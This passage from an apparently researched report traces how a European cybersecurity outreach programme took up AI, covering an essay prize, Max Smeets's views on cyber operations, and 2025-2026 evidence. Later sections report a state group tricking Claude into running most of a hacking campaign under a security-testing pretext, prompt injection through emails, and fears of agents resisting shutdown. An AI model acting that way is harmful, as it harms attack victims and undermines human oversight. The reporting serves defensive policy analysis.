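The funder, Google, publicly linked artificial intelligence (AI) to the university seminars before the subject had much of a place in ECCRI's own public discussions. In early 2024 Google announced an AI Cyber Defense Initiative, which included $2 million for research and a three-month programme for 17 start-ups. Google also said it would add AI modules to the cybersecurity seminars and offer them throughout Europe, according to TechRadar's *Google unveils AI Cyber Defense Initiative to help transform cybersecurity*. It later justified the seminars partly by the need for an "AI savvy workforce".

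AI was still a marginal subject at the Oxford Cyber Forum that June. It was one of the planned themes, but Phillips mentions it only once, in describing the Mandiant workshop, and not in her account of the three main sessions. She lists "the threat AI appears but so far isn't" with Chinese hacking methods and election security as problems the participants found hard to solve. She seems to mean that people expected a danger that hadn't yet arrived.

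### The essay prize

Later in 2024 Binding Hook launched an essay competition on AI in partnership with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The question, quoted in the conference's *MSC announces AI-Cybersecurity Essay Prize Competition*, was "How will Artificial Intelligence change cybersecurity, and what are the implications for Europe?" Entrants had until 2 January 2025 to answer it, and they also had to discuss what policymakers could do.

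The organisers asked for single-author essays of 800 to 1,200 words. Entrants could draw on their published research if they reworked it. MySchoolGist's *AI-Cybersecurity Essay Prize Competition 2025* lists the criteria, which included originality, clear argument and the use of examples or data. An essay that gave equal space to the forecast, the consequences for Europe and the policy advice would have had at most 400 words for each, so the format favoured a clear position over a careful weighing of evidence.

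The competition offered five prizes totalling €19,500, according to Mreža mira, a website that advertised it. First prize was €10,000 and second prize €5,000, which left €4,500 for the other three winners.

Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, chaired the review board. Dark Reading's *New Essay Competition Explores AI’s Role in Cybersecurity* names six other members:

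- Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google
- Klaus Hommels, an investor who chaired the board of the NATO Innovation Fund
- Mikko Hyppönen, who specialises in security and privacy
- Maria Markstedter, who set up the security company Azeria Labs
- Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament
- Max Smeets

Google, which sells AI and security products, sponsored the prize, and one of the eight judges worked there. Smeets said he hoped to hear from people in a range of disciplines about "both the opportunities and risks AI presents for cybersecurity", and to get ideas policymakers could take seriously.

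The organisers honoured the winners at the Munich conference in February 2025. Sebastian Garcia of the Stratosphere Lab in Prague came fifth with *The AI Question in Cybersecurity*. According to a summary by AI Center CTU, the AI research centre at the Czech Technical University, where the lab is based, Garcia thinks AI is changing the work of security staff as well as threats and defences. He wants Europe to act early by investing in "AI diversity", updating cybersecurity education and making policies that treat AI as both an asset and a challenge.

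The advice on education fits what Virtual Routes was already doing through the seminars. "AI diversity" is less clear, but it probably means having a range of systems and suppliers, so that a flaw in one system or a decision by one company wouldn't affect everyone at once.

The entrants disagreed about how much AI would help people discover exploits, which are ways of using a software flaw to break into a system. Smeets described the disagreement on the podcast Hear This Idea while he was still reading the essays. Some saw early signs of a revolution in finding flaws and hoped AI would also help fix them. Others thought AI would mostly find one class of flaws that are easier to detect, while the most interesting exploits would still take the best human experts a long time. Smeets was "ambivalent" and said he might lack the technical knowledge to judge.

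### What Smeets thinks AI would have to do

The interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, is mostly about why advanced hacking is hard without AI. Smeets argued in his book *No Shortcuts* that many governments have set up military cyber commands but relatively few have carried out operations meant to disrupt or destroy something. Part of the reason is legal, and better software wouldn't change it. German and Dutch commands need a parliamentary mandate, and a command that can't operate in peacetime will struggle to recruit, train and keep good people.

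Other obstacles are practical. Smeets's main example is Stuxnet, an operation against Iran's nuclear centrifuges that the United States and Israel allegedly carried out. The attackers built a replica of part of the Iranian plant to test their code on real centrifuges, so they needed nuclear scientists as well as hackers. Smeets also agrees with Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, that success depends above all on knowing the target's network better than its owners do.

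For this reason Smeets thinks people overrate "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. A zero-day may get an attacker into a system, but the attacker still has to gain wider access, avoid detection and then steal or destroy something. A deceptive email can often get the attacker in just as well. He accepts that the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 would probably have spread much less without leaked American tools, but he points to many damaging operations that used no zero-day.

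An AI system that only found flaws would therefore remove just one of several bottlenecks. Smeets says researchers should study how AI affects every stage of an operation, and how it affects defenders as well as attackers.

His biggest worry was criminals. AI helps them write deceptive emails, but he thought they had gained most from using it to understand what they steal. A gang that took gigabytes of files from a company in Latin America used to have no quick way of knowing what was in them, especially if nobody in the gang spoke the language. With AI, the gang can find the most damaging material and use it to pressure the victim.

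Smeets admitted that he had no hard evidence for this. One sign might be that criminals had become more specific in negotiations about what they held, and some of those negotiations become public. Larger ransoms would be weaker evidence, because demands also depend on the size of the company and the amount of data. The same ability would also help with hack-and-leak operations, one of Shires's research subjects, because an intruder has to find the embarrassing documents before publishing them.

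At the end of the interview, the host asked what would persuade Smeets that AI had become transformative. He suggested an AI that could do the work of a mid-level software engineer, reasoning that if it can write code for a company, it can write malware for an intelligence service. A state would also need good data and somewhere to test the results. He said cyber operations would be "qualitatively different" once cyber commands were using such systems frequently.

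This test is useful because it requires that companies build the technology and that states adopt it. But it doesn't fully answer the host's question of whether AI could give weaker groups skills that only leading states now have, because cyber commands could use AI constantly and pull further ahead of everyone else.

These are Smeets's opinions, and there is no good reason to assume Shires shares them. Shires wasn't on the prize's review board. As a managing editor of Binding Hook, he shares responsibility for what it publishes, including the winning essays, but editors often publish arguments they disagree with. The two men have written together about hackers and states, so they probably agree on some things, but that doesn't make them likely to agree on any particular point about AI.

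### A regular subject

By 2026 AI was a routine part of the organisation's programme. Virtual Routes had started an interview series called "AI over Lunch", held a talk on machine learning security, and released an AI in Cybersecurity Toolkit in November 2025. Its summer bootcamp also had AI in the title.

Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* announced that the closing event of the Milan seminars, on 7 July 2026, would pay "particular attention" to the relationship between AI and cybersecurity. YuYing Mak of Virtual Routes was to lead a panel on the subject with Pierluigi Perri and another professor. The organisers invited the programme's participants as well as cybersecurity professionals and students from outside it.

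The work has clearly changed since the Oxford forum, but this is little evidence of originality, since nearly every organisation concerned with cybersecurity took up AI in these years. The prize stands out because it came fairly early, closing ten months before the first public report of a large intrusion run mostly by AI.

### Evidence from late 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its model, Claude, into running most of a hacking campaign by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how the model handled everything from studying the targets to extracting data. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work without human guidance, and did in days what would have taken skilled people months.

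In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave early access to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before others gained the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. However, the model struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders.

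The essay entrants disagreed about AI's abilities, and the optimists were closer to the truth. The sceptics expected top human experts to keep producing the most valuable exploits, but that was no longer a safe assumption 15 months after the deadline.

Smeets's insistence on looking at the whole operation has held up better. The 2025 campaign mattered because AI carried out most of the stages, not because it found an especially clever way in. The trouble Mythos Preview had with active defenders also fits his view that getting in is only part of an operation. But the same evidence suggests that AI can carry out the later stages too, so they give defenders less lasting protection than his account of past operations might imply.

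His test for a transformed field is partly met. A model that can break into every major operating system can do more than a typical mid-level engineer, at least in this kind of work. Adoption by states is harder to see. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that the American cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, for both defending networks and disrupting opponents. The strategy shows the government's intentions but doesn't show how often its cyber command uses such agents.

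There is less evidence that AI has given weak groups advanced skills. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that the group behind the 2025 campaign was already highly capable. They expect criminals and less skilled states to face lower barriers as open models and ways of evading safeguards spread.

Hakmeh (2026) writes in the Chatham House article *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that AI has lowered the barrier to entry, but most attacks in Europe still exploit old and well-known weaknesses. One of her examples is an October 2026 attack on the refrigeration systems of about 700 French shops, which ruined large amounts of food and which France blamed on Iran. Most of the temperature controllers were reportedly old models that no longer received security updates, according to Arabi21 Lite's *ثغرات قديمة وذكاء اصطناعي.. 4 تهديدات تضرب الأمن السيبراني في أوروبا* (2026), an Arabic account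 of Hakmeh's article. Attackers don't need the kind of preparation Stuxnet took when so much physical equipment is so poorly protected.

Hakmeh thinks AI has so far changed the speed and scale of attacks more than their nature. She cites ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found that attackers in 2025 mainly used commercially available AI tools to strengthen abilities they already had. She also cites Britain's NCSC, which had seen no new class of attack in the incidents it handled.

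Neither finding rules out a bigger change. ENISA's finding covers a year that ended before Mythos Preview appeared, and the NCSC can only count the incidents it knows about. Attacks can also become much more dangerous without belonging to a new class, for example if AI lets a few people use old methods against hundreds of organisations at once. ENISA's language had become stronger by November 2026, when it warned that AI was "industrialising" cyberattacks and shortening the time defenders have to respond, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

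The practical advice is much the same on either view. Arabi21 Lite reports that ENISA found security updates already existed for two-thirds of the flaws that attackers exploit. Hakmeh mainly fears that attackers will use AI to find flaws before organisations install the updates. This supports the basic help that students give through the seminars, though a single visit is less useful if the organisation then has to keep up with more frequent updates.

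### A tool or a risk in itself

Virtual Routes treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders. The essay question was how AI would change cybersecurity, and Smeets discussed what criminals and cyber commands could do with it. In both cases, the danger comes from people who mean harm, and many governments take a similar view. The European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026) contrasts AI's value for security with the ways people can misuse it to find flaws and automate attacks.

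Csernatoni and Pawlak think this view leaves out the risks that AI agents themselves create. An agent needs broad access to be useful, and it may act on instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or web page. It can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a coding error had led its Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings meant to prevent it. Csernatoni and Pawlak also warn that faults could turn autonomous systems into "semi-independent threat actors" that people would struggle to redirect or shut down. The Copilot error is good evidence that AI systems can cause harm without an attack, but not that they could become threat actors, since the assistant wasn't pursuing any aim of its own.

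Ciaran Martin, who spoke at the 2024 Oxford forum, also thinks the debate mixes up two problems. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Martin (2026) writes that one is what malicious hackers will do with new AI abilities and the other is who is accountable for what AI agents do. He wants the leading AI companies to propose a realistic legal framework for that accountability instead of asking governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences.

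Some of the organisation's work touches on the second problem. Garcia's essay called for policies that treat AI as a challenge as well as an asset, and a lawyer trained in the seminars helped write a plan for adopting AI at the school in Bollate. But these are individual contributions, and the plan concerned only one school's rules.

The seminars would be a good place to do more work on AI. Many of the charities, schools and small businesses that students visit will already use AI assistants, often without a specialist to set them up. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend limiting what such systems can access, recording what they do and being able to suspend them. When students check passwords and updates on a visit, they could also check what the assistants can access.
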